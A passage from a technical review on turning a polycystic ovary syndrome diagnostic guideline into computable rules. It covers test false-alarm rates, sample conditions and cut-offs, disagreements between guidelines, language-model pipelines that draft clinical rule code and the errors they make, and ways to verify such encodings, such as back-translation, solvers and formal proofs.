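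| Number of tests | Healthy people with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 13 | 49% |

The last row is plausible. *Polycystic Ovary Syndrome in Adolescence* (Manique and Ferreira, 2022) describes a first round of laboratory work for adolescents with up to 13 items, before any tests of blood sugar or fats.

These figures are only a guide because, as Böttcher and Felder point out, real test results may be correlated, in which case false alarms tend to occur in the same people and fewer patients have any. Specificity also varies between tests. Prolactin matters here only when it is high, so only about half of the usual 5% would count as false alarms. The false alarm rate for 17-hydroxyprogesterone was higher, at 8.3%, and 124 of the 193 raised results in the radioimmunoassay group came from women without the disorder.

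When several tests look for the same disease, accepting any positive result at least improves the chance of finding it. In PMOS, each test looks for a different disease, so a fifth test adds false alarms without making the other four more sensitive.

To keep a false alarm from becoming a false diagnosis, the workflow can require a second, more specific test before it changes a status to "present", as doctors already do with the stimulation test. Böttcher and Felder show that the order of two such tests affects their expected cost but not how much information they provide, so the cheap blood test should usually come before the injection. However, the patient's diagnosis stays open until the second result arrives.

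### Results that don't count

A normal result rules out a disease only if the sample was suitable and the program reads the number correctly. The accuracy figures for 17-hydroxyprogesterone depend on several conditions that a simple comparison with a cut-off would not check.

**Time of day and cycle phase.** The Endocrine Society recommends taking the sample before 8 a.m. The level falls during the day, so an afternoon sample may look normal in a patient who has the disorder. A sample taken after ovulation can give a false positive, but a normal result from that phase is still reassuring. A program therefore needs both the time of the sample and the date of the last period. It also needs a rule for patients with no cycle to count from, since about a quarter of the women in Nakhleh and colleagues' study had no periods.

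Nakhleh and colleagues excluded 141 women who had recently filled a prescription for an oestrogen-containing contraceptive, hormone replacement or a steroid drug that can suppress the adrenal glands, so their sensitivity of 93% doesn't apply to a woman on the pill. Manique and Ferreira add that a sexually active adolescent who stops the pill for three months before androgen tests needs another form of contraception during that time.

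The Israeli laboratory replaced radioimmunoassay with ELISA in 2015. In 48 samples tested by both methods, ELISA results averaged about 34% higher. A sample that measured 6.1 nmol/L by the old method would measure about 8.2 by ELISA, which matches the best ELISA cut-off the researchers found. If a program kept the old cut-off after the change, sensitivity would stay the same but specificity would fall from 92.3% to 84.5%, doubling the number of false alarms. The Endocrine Society prefers a third method, mass spectrometry, but the cut-offs for that method are still evolving.

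The problem also affects the inclusion criteria. In *Influence of state-of-the-art laboratory techniques on the phenotyping of women*, a study of 359 women with PMOS, routine methods gave a median testosterone level of 1.8 nmol/L and mass spectrometry gave 1.1 nmol/L.

Laboratories report 17-hydroxyprogesterone, the screening test for non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia, in different units. The usual cut-off is about 6 nmol/L, which is 2 ng/mL or 200 ng/dL. A patient with a result of 2.8 ng/mL, or about 8.5 nmol/L, needs a stimulation test. If the program loses the unit and reads the result as 2.8 nmol/L, it will mark the disorder as excluded.

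Together, these conditions give the following rule for an adult, in which "cut-off" means the value for the laboratory's own method.

| Result | Status | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or method unknown, or patient on the pill or steroids | Inconclusive | Find the missing detail, or repeat the test under the right conditions |
| Below the cut-off, early morning | Excluded | None |
| Below the cut-off, later in the day | Inconclusive | Repeat in the morning |
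| Above the cut-off, after ovulation | Inconclusive | Repeat early in the next cycle |
| From the cut-off to 30 nmol/L, before ovulation | Inconclusive | Stimulation test |
| Above 30 nmol/L, before ovulation | Present | Refer to a specialist for confirmation |

### Which tests guideline bodies require

Guideline bodies disagree about which alternatives need a test at all. Palomba and colleagues compared eight documents on thyroid testing before a PMOS diagnosis.

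| Document | Exclude thyroid disease? | Test named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health meeting (1990) | No | None | None |
| Rotterdam workshop (2003) | No, though a routine TSH test is acceptable | None | Uncommon in women with PMOS |
| Androgen Excess Society (2006) | Yes, but not mandatory | None | Can disturb ovulation, although uncommon |
| Endocrine Society (2013) | Suggested | TSH | May be present in women with irregular cycles |
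| Three US and international societies (2015) | Yes | None | None |
| Expert scientific statement (2015) | Yes | None | None |
| International guideline (2018) | Not discussed | None | None |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (2018) | Yes | TSH | Common in women with menstrual disorders |

Much of this disagreement comes from different starting probabilities, since the Rotterdam workshop looked at women with PMOS and the American College looked at women with menstrual disorders. The odds formula should use the second group's probability, because the program evaluates a patient with irregular cycles before anyone knows whether she has PMOS. The Androgen Excess Society agreed that thyroid disease was uncommon but thought testing might still be cost-effective, so it had a lower testing threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's terms.

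The international panel did not discuss thyroid disease in 2018 but required a TSH test in 2023. Even so, most of the eight documents do not name a test, and only the Endocrine Society explains how to read the result. It treats a TSH above the normal range as a sign of an underactive thyroid and a TSH below 0.1 mIU/L as a sign of an overactive thyroid.

The adolescent work-up in Manique and Ferreira's review almost reverses the international list. It should include a pregnancy test, LH, FSH, a blood count, a metabolic profile and a test for inflammation. It only "may" include thyroid function, prolactin and 17-hydroxyprogesterone, although the review requires doctors to rule out the diseases these three tests detect. Joham and colleagues list severe insulin resistance and acromegaly, an excess of growth hormone, among the conditions that doctors should consider without routine blood tests.

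The encoder should follow the guideline that the clinic has adopted and tell its clinicians where other guidelines disagree. Combining all these lists would create a long list that no panel has approved and would cause more false alarms. Keeping only the tests that every guideline requires would be worse, since the 1990 criteria do not require a thyroid test and the list could end up almost empty.

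### The case against diagnoses of exclusion

Some specialties have concluded that requiring doctors to exclude every other possible cause does more harm than good. There is always another rare disease to test for, and more tests produce more false positives. Meanwhile, doctors tell patients only what they don't have, and patients wait months or years for treatment.

Functional neurological disorder, which causes symptoms such as weakness or seizures without the damage that usually explains them, used to be a diagnosis of this kind. Since 2013, the DSM-5 criteria have required positive evidence that the symptom is incompatible with recognised disease. In Hoover's sign, for example, a patient can't push a weak leg down on request but pushes it down with normal strength while lifting the other leg. The criteria still include an open exclusion clause, but doctors don't have to test for every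 alternative to meet it. Stone and colleagues' 2005 review of 27 studies found that, since the 1970s, only about 4% of patients later turned out to have another disease that explained their symptoms.

Doctors now diagnose irritable bowel syndrome from a pattern of abdominal pain linked to bowel habits, usually with a few simple tests. A Danish trial by Begtrup and colleagues (2013) supports this approach. It randomly assigned 302 primary care patients to a diagnosis based on symptoms and a few blood tests, or to more extensive testing that included a bowel examination. After a year, the first group's quality of life was no worse, and their care cost less. Neither strategy found any bowel cancer, inflammatory bowel disease or coeliac disease. But the patients were all 50 or younger and had no alarm signs such as bleeding, and a trial of this size could easily miss a rare disease.

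The 2010 criteria for fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain, required that no other disorder explain the pain. A 2016 revision dropped that requirement, so the diagnosis is valid whatever other illnesses the patient has. Under the 2010 rule, a patient with rheumatoid arthritis could have trouble getting a fibromyalgia diagnosis even if she had both conditions.

The opposite case is a disease that kills or disables while doctors wait. Tuberculous meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, is usually fatal without treatment, and no quick test rules it out reliably. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* explains that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. Doctors should therefore treat such patients at a lower probability of disease, and a test must be very sensitive before a negative result justifies stopping treatment.

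The right approach for a condition depends largely on how well its features separate it from the alternatives. Hoover's sign is useful because it is uncommon in people whose weakness comes from a stroke. PMOS has no such sign. In the radioimmunoassay group of Nakhleh and colleagues' study, 48.6% of the women with the adrenal disorder had hirsutism, compared with 51.5% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.94 (48.6% divided by 51.5%), so hirsutism is almost no help in deciding which of the two conditions a woman has.

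The decision also depends on how harmful it would be to miss the alternative and how likely it is to become apparent in time. An androgen-producing tumour is dangerous but rare, and usually causes warning signs such as rapidly worsening symptoms, so it makes sense to investigate only patients with those signs, as the PMOS guideline recommends. Non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia is seldom dangerous to the woman, but it causes no such warning signs and can affect her children. Some of the children Chagas and colleagues studied had one severely altered copy of the gene and one mildly altered copy. A woman with that combination can have a child with the severe form of the disease if the father is also a carrier.

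For PMOS, this supports a short list of compulsory blood tests together with red flags for the rarer causes. The list could be shorter if researchers found a positive sign that distinguished PMOS from other conditions. Nakhleh and colleagues' ratio of LH to FSH is a candidate, since it tends to be high in PMOS and low in the adrenal disorder. But the best cut-off in the radioimmunoassay group had a specificity of only 46.8%, so using it alone would have meant further tests for more than half of the women without the adrenal disorder.

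## Drafting the encoding with a language model

Once a team has settled its cut-offs, writing the program usually takes clinicians and engineers a long time. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which experts had to write 296 rules together. A language model can produce a first draft in minutes, but the draft may contain errors that are hard to notice because the code still runs.

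### The usual pipeline

Asking a model for the whole program in one request works poorly, so most recent systems divide the work into steps like these:

1. Split the guideline into pieces.
2. Extract the concepts in each piece, such as symptoms, tests and diseases.
3. Fix a vocabulary, so that every rule uses the same name for the same thing.
4. Generate the rules, using only that vocabulary.
5. Run software that checks the rules for errors such as bad syntax or undefined names.
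6. Return the error messages to the model for repair, usually with a limit of a few attempts.

Meaning can be lost in the first step. In the PMOS guideline, the two-of-three rule is in the context statement, the cycle thresholds are in a recommendation, and the FSH test appears only in the flow chart. A model that receives only one of these pieces doesn't have the information in the others. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reduces this problem with a shared store of definitions. The software looks up the definitions relevant to each piece and gives them to the model along with the text.

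Limits on the number of pieces can omit more of a guideline. *MedGuideX* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to turn 841 guidelines into 2,793 Python functions. It took at most four pieces from each document and at most two recommendations from each piece. Under those limits, it would keep no more than eight of the PMOS guideline's 254 items.

The system also has to rejoin the pieces. In *Guideline2Graph*, Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026) tested this on a long prostate cancer guideline, using an unnamed model that reads page images as well as text. Their system first separates pages with decisions from pages of references and other material. It then cuts the decision pages into sections, looking one page ahead to avoid splitting a table. For each section, it identifies the entry and end points and builds a chart outward from the entry points. Finally, it merges boxes from different sections that mean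 the same thing.

The test covered a single guideline, for which human reviewers drew a reference chart with 32 boxes and 56 arrows. The system recovered 30 of the boxes and 49 of the arrows, while AutoKG, a more general tool running on the same model, recovered 25 boxes and 9 arrows. However, the system's chart also had 22 boxes and 22 arrows with no match in the reference, for totals of 52 and 71. An extra arrow is a route that the panel never approved, and in PMOS it could bypass the exclusion step.

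Merging similar boxes helps when the PMOS flow chart repeats "exclude other causes" on three routes. But if the system merged the adult and adolescent boxes for a patient with only one feature, the result would be harmful, because the program would then send teenagers for an ultrasound.

### Logic rules from NICE cancer guidelines

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programming in three stages. The model first listed the medical terms in the text. It then defined the relations between them, such as "have" for a patient's symptom and "offer" for a recommended test. Finally, it wrote rules using only those terms and relations. People can read and correct the output of each stage before the next begins.

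Each request included six worked examples, all from the pancreatic cancer guidance. The model failed to write a valid program without examples, but produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer with them.

Three clinicians compared every rule with the original text. They judged most of the pancreatic rules correct, but only 54.8% of the lung translations. A simpler method, which gave the model the same examples but asked for the rules in a single step, scored 58.2% on lung cancer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The staged method left fewer recommendations untranslated. The lung result better indicates what a team could expect with a new guideline, because none of the examples came from the lung guideline.

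The researchers tested the pancreatic rules on 20 vignettes written by oncologists. The model turned each vignette into facts, and a solver applied the rules to them. Precision was 0.894, recall was 0.766 and F1 was 0.825. The researchers attribute most of the errors to facts that the model missed or added when it read the vignettes. The vignettes triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest remain untested.

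The clinicians' reviews showed several kinds of translation error:

- **Dropped qualifiers.** This was the most common kind. The model sometimes left out "urgent", or recommended surveillance without naming the disease to watch for.
- **Lost order.** One recommendation calls for a scan before doctors drain the bile duct. The model never represented the drainage as a separate step, so the rule could not put the scan before it.
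- **No translation.** The model often skipped text that wasn't in if-then form, such as advice on how cancer services should organise access to scans.
- **Invented content.** This was rare. In the one pancreatic case, the model replaced an ordinary CT scan with a specialised one that nearby passages mentioned often.

The researchers' own examples also contained errors. NICE advises considering an urgent scan for people "aged 60 and over" with weight loss and another symptom, but the example rule in the prompt required an age above 60 and "unexplained" weight loss. The model still got both details right in the version of the rule printed in the article.

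One rule in the examples tests for the absence of jaundice with "not", which would be dangerous in an exclusion step because it treats a missing entry as a healthy finding. The researchers acknowledge that real records would need separate entries for absent and unknown findings.

The other pattern turns "do not offer" into a constraint, a rule that forbids a combination of facts. If another rule recommends the forbidden test for the same patient, the program has no solution and returns nothing. A clinical program should report the conflict instead.

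### CQL from NHS flow charts

Abioye and colleagues' PathWISE system starts from flow charts. A vision model records each box's text, position, colour and type, and where each arrow starts and ends. Ordinary software then traces every route through the chart. A language model tries to translate each box into CQL and flags any it can't translate without guessing.

The model next writes the definitions, taking medical codes from an approved dictionary. If the dictionary has no code for a concept, the model must insert a marker so that a person can supply one. A standard CQL compiler, which translates the definitions into a form that machines can run, checks them and returns any errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair. Finally, the model writes the rules that assign patients to each route.

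The researchers tested PathWISE on five NHS cancer flow charts with 182 boxes and 363 patient journeys in total. They tried three set-ups: Claude Sonnet alone, Gemini Pro Vision alone, and a hybrid in which Gemini read the charts and Claude wrote the code. They don't give the models' version numbers.

| Set-up | Boxes that passed the audit | Boxes marked uncomputable | Problems found in the charts | Compiled |
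|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 89 of 182 (48.9%) | 7 | 150 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini | 11 of 183 (6.0%) | 55 | 205 | 5 of 5 |
| Hybrid | 68 of 182 (37.4%) | 14 | 189 | 5 of 5 |

The pass rate depends heavily on the model. On the colorectal chart, Claude passed 50 of 73 boxes and Gemini passed one. The 544 problems are a total across all three set-ups, so the same phrase may be counted three times. Most problems were ambiguous wording, such as "high risk of lung cancer" with no threshold. In the lung chart, red boxes marked treatment deadlines at days 28 and 49, but no written rule explained the colour.

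PathWISE replaces each uncomputable box with the value "false" and a comment. A journey is a chain of "and" conditions, so one "false" means no patient can match it. Under "not", the same placeholder becomes "true" and could help confirm a diagnosis. CQL's "null" would be a safer placeholder because it keeps the answer unknown in both cases.

The routing rules cover every journey in the extracted chart, which may differ from the chart on paper. The extracted colorectal chart has 73 boxes but only 64 arrows. Connecting 73 boxes takes at least 72 arrows, so either the original chart has separate parts or the vision model missed some connections. NHS England analysts who studied the same five documents independently found 37 problems, including 18 with the structure of the charts. PathWISE detects structural problems only indirectly.

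In a final test on 25 artificial patient records, the hybrid set-up reached the right outcome for 18 (72%). For the other seven, it referred specific criteria to a clinician for review. That is a sensible way to fail, but the test covered at most 25 of the 363 journeys.

### Why code that compiles may be wrong

All 15 PathWISE libraries compiled, although in every set-up more than half of the boxes failed the audit. A compiler checks whether the code follows the rules of the language. It can't compare the code with the guideline. For example, it would accept any one of these definitions of a long menstrual cycle in an adult:

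```
define "Long Cycle": "Cycle Length in Days" > 35
define "Long Cycle": "Cycle Length in Days" >= 35
define "Long Cycle": "Cycle Length in Days" > 45
define "Long Cycle": false
```

Only the first matches the PMOS guideline. The third uses the limit for girls one to three years after their first period, and the last is a placeholder. Compiling doesn't show that the definitions are correct, because a library in which every definition was "false" would also compile.

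*Agentic Generation of Structured Clinical Specifications for Digital Healthcare Services* (Guindani, Camilli and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the validity and clinical quality of 80 decision trees written by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The trees covered two treatment tasks, adjusting a ventilator and controlling anaesthesia. Most drafts took between one and three minutes. After up to three attempts, 78 of the 80 trees (97.5%) had valid syntax.

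The researchers then ran the 40 ventilator trees on a simulated patient. Only 25 (62.5%) stabilised at least as many vital signs as a doctor did in the same simulation. Two other doctors rated the trees on a five-point scale. The ventilator trees averaged between 3.6 and 3.9, and the anaesthesia trees between 2.4 and 2.7.

GPT-5 mini produced valid code for every tree on the first attempt, while Gemini did so for 22 of 40, yet the doctors' ratings of the two models did not differ significantly. A model's ability to write valid code is therefore a poor guide to whether the medical content is correct.

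### Hundreds of diseases at once

In *GuideSkill*, Cao, Shen and colleagues (2026) automated the process on a much larger scale. They began with 37,970 documents and removed unreliable sources, very short texts, pages without practical advice and the longest 5%, leaving 3,938 guidelines. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 1,200 diagnostic rules from these. The system then merged all the rules for each disease category, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each merged text into a Python function, giving 349 in all.

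Each function rates how well a patient's findings support its disease, from 0 (not supported) to 3 (confirmed). To diagnose a patient, the system has a language model rank five candidate diagnoses and combines this ranking with the functions' scores. With GPT-5.4, the system averaged 54.6% accuracy on four sets of test cases, compared with 47.7% for the model alone and 48.3% for the model when it could look up guideline text. A second version, which also learned from 13,052 solved cases, reached 57.0%.

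One clinician reviewed ten functions, five of which came from guidelines. Of the 42 original rules in those five, 95.2% agreed with the guideline. Only one function needed major revision. It was correct at first, but the system then overgeneralised from one of the solved cases. On 51 unseen cases, the functions' ratings matched the clinician's only 43% of the time, though 86% were within one level.

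The extraction step keeps only rules that conclude that a patient has or doesn't have a disease, and discards advice on which tests to order. For PMOS, the instruction to measure TSH, prolactin and 17-hydroxyprogesterone in every patient could therefore disappear before anyone writes code.

Merging by disease code would lose more. GuideSkill merges guidelines whose codes share the first three characters in ICD-10, the WHO's classification of diseases. PMOS has the code E28.2, and primary ovarian insufficiency, one of the conditions doctors must rule out before diagnosing PMOS, has the code E28.3. Both would fall into one function for category E28, which could not rule out one condition before diagnosing the other. Merging also combines guidelines that disagree. The prompt instructs the model to keep every distinct criterion, so the result could be a set of requirements that no panel approved.

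The published functions also reduce the exclusion step to a single value, "mimics_excluded", which means that the patient has none of the diseases that resemble the one in question. In one example, a woman has stomach ulcers and granulomas, clusters of immune cells that occur in sarcoidosis, Crohn's disease and tuberculosis. The sarcoidosis function gave the top score because the case contained no evidence for the other diseases. The published explanation cites a lack of evidence for tuberculosis but no negative test. A PMOS workflow would mark tuberculosis as "not tested".

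The example also conflicts with the system's own formula. The language model ranked Crohn's disease first and sarcoidosis second. With the default weights, the combined scores are 0.83 for Crohn's disease and 0.75 for sarcoidosis, so the system should have chosen Crohn's disease. The researchers report that it chose sarcoidosis, the correct diagnosis.

### Documentation or model ability

Yan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Translating Multimodal Phenotype Documentations*, tested how the parts of a source document given to a model affect the queries it writes. They gave OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 the documents defining five phenotype algorithms, either in full, with only the text and tables, or with only the diagrams. Each model wrote a plain-language outline, checked the outline against the document, turned it into a database query and checked the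 query. Two experts scored the 30 queries on seven qualities.

Text alone worked almost as well as the full document, but diagrams alone gave much worse results. Both models did best on autoimmune disease, whose definition already set out the logic step by step, much like code. Given only the diagrams for inherited high cholesterol, both models left out crucial exclusion criteria, including other causes of high cholesterol.

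Yan and colleagues conclude that documentation, more than model ability, was the main bottleneck. Their results show that clearer text leads to better code, but with only two models, both from 2025, they can't show how much a stronger model would help. The diagrams may have lacked details that were in the text, in which case no model could have recovered them.

For PMOS, the model needs both the text and the flow chart, because each contains information missing from the other. A team could first write out the chart as text and have a clinician check it.

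Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, used two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to draft rules from treatment guidelines. They then corrected the drafts using software audits, test cases and their own review. In one test, a small model, Qwen3-8B, read the patient cases and the finished rules determined the conclusions. These matched the reference answers 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% when Qwen3-8B also applied the guideline itself. In another test, with multiple-choice questions, the advantage was less than one percentage point. Both tests used the corrected rules, so they don't show how many errors the drafts contained.

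### How the errors compare with those of people

The table gives examples of translation errors from the NICE study and from Yan and colleagues, with a similar error that could occur in PMOS.

| Error | What the model did | Possible PMOS version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Left out "urgent" | Counts any acne in adolescents, not only severe acne |
| Lost order | Ignored that a scan must come before a procedure | Requests an ultrasound before the androgen test |
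| Shifted boundary | Wrote "at least 3 times" for "more than 3 times" | Requires more than 20 follicles instead of at least 20 |
| Simplified logic | Accepted one diagnosis where the definition required several over time | Accepts one feature instead of two |
| Invented content | Added a laboratory threshold that the definition lacked | Makes up a cut-off for AMH |
| Incomplete codes | Left out codes for some drugs | Finds only some of a hospital's prolactin results |
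| Lost exclusion | Left out other causes of high cholesterol | Never requests 17-hydroxyprogesterone |
| No translation | Skipped text that wasn't in if-then form | Misses the two-of-three rule in the context statement |

People make many of the same mistakes as language models. Joham and colleagues changed the boundary for follicles in their review of PMOS, and the NICE researchers changed an age limit in their own prompt. The two encodings of a blood pressure guideline that Georg and colleagues compared differed in most of their logic. Judging a translation is also partly subjective. The clinicians who graded the staged NICE rules reached good but far from perfect agreement (kappa 0.716).

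A human encoder who is unsure can ask the guideline's developers, as the eMERGE implementers did hundreds of times. A model that has to produce a complete program may fill a gap in the guideline with something plausible, without marking it as a guess. The PathWISE audit shows that a model can also look for gaps when given that task. Each set-up reported between 117 and 158 ambiguous passages, while the NHS England analysts listed four. Some of the extra reports may be phrases that any cancer doctor would understand, but people also tend to overlook vague words.

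None of these studies had experienced human encoders and a model encode the same guideline, then had reviewers grade both results without knowing which was which. The NICE researchers leave a comparison of time and effort to future work. It is therefore unclear whether a model's draft has more errors than a person's, or how much time it saves after accounting for expert corrections.

A team drafting the PMOS program can still write its prompt to avoid the known errors. The prompt can supply the vocabulary and the four status values, and ask for the source passage behind every rule. It should also tell the model to list missing cut-offs as questions for the clinicians and never fill them in itself.

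## Checking the encoding against the guideline

Even a well-written prompt leaves errors in the draft, so the team has to compare the encoding with the guideline. Scott, Heigl and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling clinical narrative as computable knowledge*, describe work to put NICE guidance into computable form. They define the qualities that such a comparison should look for:

- **Fidelity** means that the product represents the guideline correctly, with nothing missing and nothing added without explanation.
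- **Traceability** means that the developer can show where each element of the guideline appears in the product, and where each element of the product came from.
- **Consistency** means that a developer translates different guidelines in one standard way, and that the resulting logic agrees with other products' versions of the same text.

Fidelity to the guideline matters most to the patient, because a program can be fully traceable and still contain a wrong threshold, and two products can be consistent with each other while making the same mistake.

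### Reviewing clause by clause

The simplest check is to read the guideline and the code side by side. Reviewers need to compare them in both directions, from guideline to code and from code to guideline, because checking in only one direction misses some errors.

| Direction | Question for the reviewer | PMOS error it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline to code | Which rule carries out this passage? | No rule requests 17-hydroxyprogesterone |
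| Code to guideline | Which passage supports this rule? | A cut-off for AMH that the panel never gave |

A reviewer who reads only the code is unlikely to notice a missing rule, so the review should start from a list of every relevant passage in the guideline, including the context statement and the flow chart.

Checking code against a guideline's diagrams requires particular care. Scott and colleagues held a workshop on NICE's type 2 diabetes guideline, where participants found the guideline's visual summary of drug treatment confusing, partly because it used its own notation. They concluded that the summary showed how clinicians think about the problem but did not fully describe a process. Anyone checking code against it box by box would find mismatches that are not errors.

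Clinicians also have to understand the code they are reviewing. In the NICE cancer study, *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* gave reviewers the original statement, the rule and a version of the rule in controlled language, which has a restricted vocabulary and sentence structure.

Clause-by-clause review can miss errors that arise when rules interact. A reviewer who has just read the guideline may also think the code matches it when it does not.

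### Translating the code back

Back-translation reduces that last problem. Someone who has not seen the guideline turns the code back into plain sentences, and clinicians compare those sentences with the original.

Von Dincklage, Bublitz and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-Interpretable Quality Indicators for Intensive Care Medicine*, used this method on ten German quality indicators, which measure whether intensive care units deliver recommended care. They split the indicators into 31 measurable parts and wrote each as a sentence containing only medical concepts, numerical limits and the words AND, OR and NOT. Nine clinicians from six university hospitals, including the indicators' main authors, reviewed these sentences. The team then encoded 22 parts in FHIR, leaving out nine about topics such as written procedures and staffing. A data specialist who did not know the original wording translated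 the code back into the same kind of sentence for a second review.

The first draft contained "a high number of errors" in both the logic and the medical concepts. The researchers do not give a count, so it is unclear how many errors each review caught. Many later corrections made vague text exact. For example, one indicator limited the volume of each ventilator breath to "≤6-7 mL/kg", which gives a program two limits. The final version uses 6 mL per kilogram of ideal body weight.

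Some discrepancies remain between the published breakdown and the published back-translation:

- The breakdown includes a part on adjusting the ventilator's end-of-breath pressure to the patient, which is missing from the back-translation.
- The blood culture indicator covers all intensive care patients in the breakdown, but only those on antibiotics in the back-translation.
- The nutrition indicator includes patients with a body mass index of exactly 30 in the breakdown and excludes them in the back-translation.

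These differences may be mistakes in the article or deliberate changes, since the clinicians also changed some indicators during the review. The body mass index discrepancy, like the one about 20 follicles in PMOS, concerns a boundary value. The reviewers worked without a checklist, and the researchers did not measure how well the reviewers agreed.

Back-translation can also hide an error. A rule that requires a normal thyroid test and a rule that accepts a missing one could both come back as "thyroid disease excluded". The controlled language therefore needs separate phrases for "tested and normal" and "no result on record". A translator with medical knowledge may correct a mistake without noticing, for example by writing "severe acne" where the code has only "acne".

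In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automated the process with language models. A model turns a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and then turns that English into logic again. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, looks for a case in which the two logical versions differ. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Under the full system, which also repaired errors, meaning changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed, according to a separate comparison of the English texts.

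Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the logic can pass the check and still be wrong. Suppose the model turns "longer than 35 days" into "at least 35 days". An accurate back-translation gives "35 days or more", which becomes "at least 35 days" again, so the two versions match and the error remains. A person still has to compare the back-translation with the guideline.

### Encoding the guideline twice

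Another check is to have two people encode the same text independently. If their programs give different verdicts for the same patient, either one of them made a mistake or the text allows both readings. Comparing verdicts works better than comparing code, because there are many correct ways to write the same rule.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 encode each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times, then used a solver to compare the encodings. The encodings differed for twelve requirements (19%). In their example, a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the encodings differ on whether the range includes its end points. The solver finds the exact values at which the encodings differ, which gives reviewers a specific question to answer.

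If two encoders interpret the PMOS testosterone recommendation differently, the solver will produce an example patient with only one raised result, and the team can ask the guideline panel about her.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Runs of the same model are likely to share a preferred reading, so the other 52 requirements may still be ambiguous. After the model reworded the 12 flagged requirements, each produced a single version, but the new wording may not be what the authors meant. Two doctors from the same clinic may also share assumptions, so it helps to choose encoders with different backgrounds.

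### Checking the logic by machine

Software can also look for faults in the encoding alone. Hall and Eiers had their solver ask four questions:

1. Can all the rules hold at the same time?
2. Can the conditions for each rule ever occur?
3. Is it possible to break each rule?
4. Do the other rules already guarantee this one?

The dialysis requirements passed the first three checks, but two of the 64 were redundant. One covered venous pressure falling below its lower limit, which could never happen because another requirement kept the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Hall and Eiers treat such a finding as a reason for an engineer to review both requirements, because one may be too strict.

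A redundant rule can also be a sign that the encoder misread the PMOS guideline. If the encoder counts one cycle of 36 days as irregular, the separate rule about a single cycle of more than 90 days never changes the result. The panel presumably included the 90-day rule for a reason, so the encoder should ask how many cycles of more than 35 days the panel meant to require.

According to Altammami and colleagues, automated checks in several studies found contradictory recommendations, dead ends and overlapping drug schedules, problems that human reviewers often miss. Contradictions are seldom explicit. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026), which covers patients with several diseases, explains that guidelines often conflict where their conditional exclusions overlap. In PMOS, a rule that counts ovarian findings toward the diagnosis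 in every adult would conflict with one that ignores them for eight years after the first period.

An instruction that is sensible for most patients can create a dead end for others. For example, a program may ask for a repeat 17-hydroxyprogesterone test early in the next cycle. If the patient has no periods, the program will wait forever.

These checks cannot detect a wrong rule that is consistent with the others. For example, applying the adolescent limit of 45 days to adults would not create a contradiction, nor would it cause an error in the compiler that PathWISE used.

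### Proving that a property always holds

A team can go further and prove that the encoding has a certain property for every possible patient. The best-known attempt is Protocure, a project funded by the European Union. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) reports the project's work on an American guideline for jaundice in newborns and a Dutch guideline for type 2 diabetes. The team wrote both in Asbru, the language that represents time in detail, and then translated the Asbru versions for KIV, a theorem prover (software that helps a person construct a proof and checks its steps).

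Most of the problems came to light while the team was writing the Asbru versions, before it tried to prove anything.

| Guideline | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

The jaundice guideline is for healthy newborns and does not class babies who develop jaundice in their first 24 hours as healthy. But it also advises a blood test for those babies. Three medical experts considered most of the jaundice problems minor. They rated about half of the diabetes problems as very serious, and one as extremely serious.

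The team then tested the jaundice encoding against a quality standard from another organisation. The standard allows at most one test of bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, after light treatment ends. An attempt to prove that the encoding meets this standard failed and produced a counterexample, in which a baby has light treatment once, stays under observation for more than 24 hours, and has two tests. The proof succeeded once the team assumed that bilirubin is normal when treatment stops, that observation lasts less than 24 hours, and that bilirubin is still normal afterwards. Medical experts agreed that these assumptions hold for most newborns. The whole exercise took more than a year of one person's time.

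Model checking is faster because software searches the possible states without a person guiding the proof. *Verification of medical guidelines by model checking* (Bäumler, Balser et al., 2006) checked about 400 properties of the jaundice encoding in 3.5 hours. About 360 were structural, such as whether every plan can start and eventually end, and 40 were medical. To keep the search manageable, the researchers replaced each condition that involved time with a random true or false. This produced some failures that couldn't happen in reality, so someone had to examine each failure.

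One real failure involved intensive light treatment, which should stop if bilirubin does not fall within four to six hours. The encoders had made this stopping rule too weak, and the software found a case in which treatment continued even though bilirubin had not fallen. Ten Teije and colleagues had proved that an encoding with a different stopping rule met a similar goal. A proof applies only to the version it was done on, so a team has to repeat it after every change.

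For PMOS, these properties would be worth proving:

- The program never returns "confirmed" while a required test is missing.
- An adolescent's ovaries never contribute to a diagnosis.
- Every patient eventually receives a verdict or a review date.

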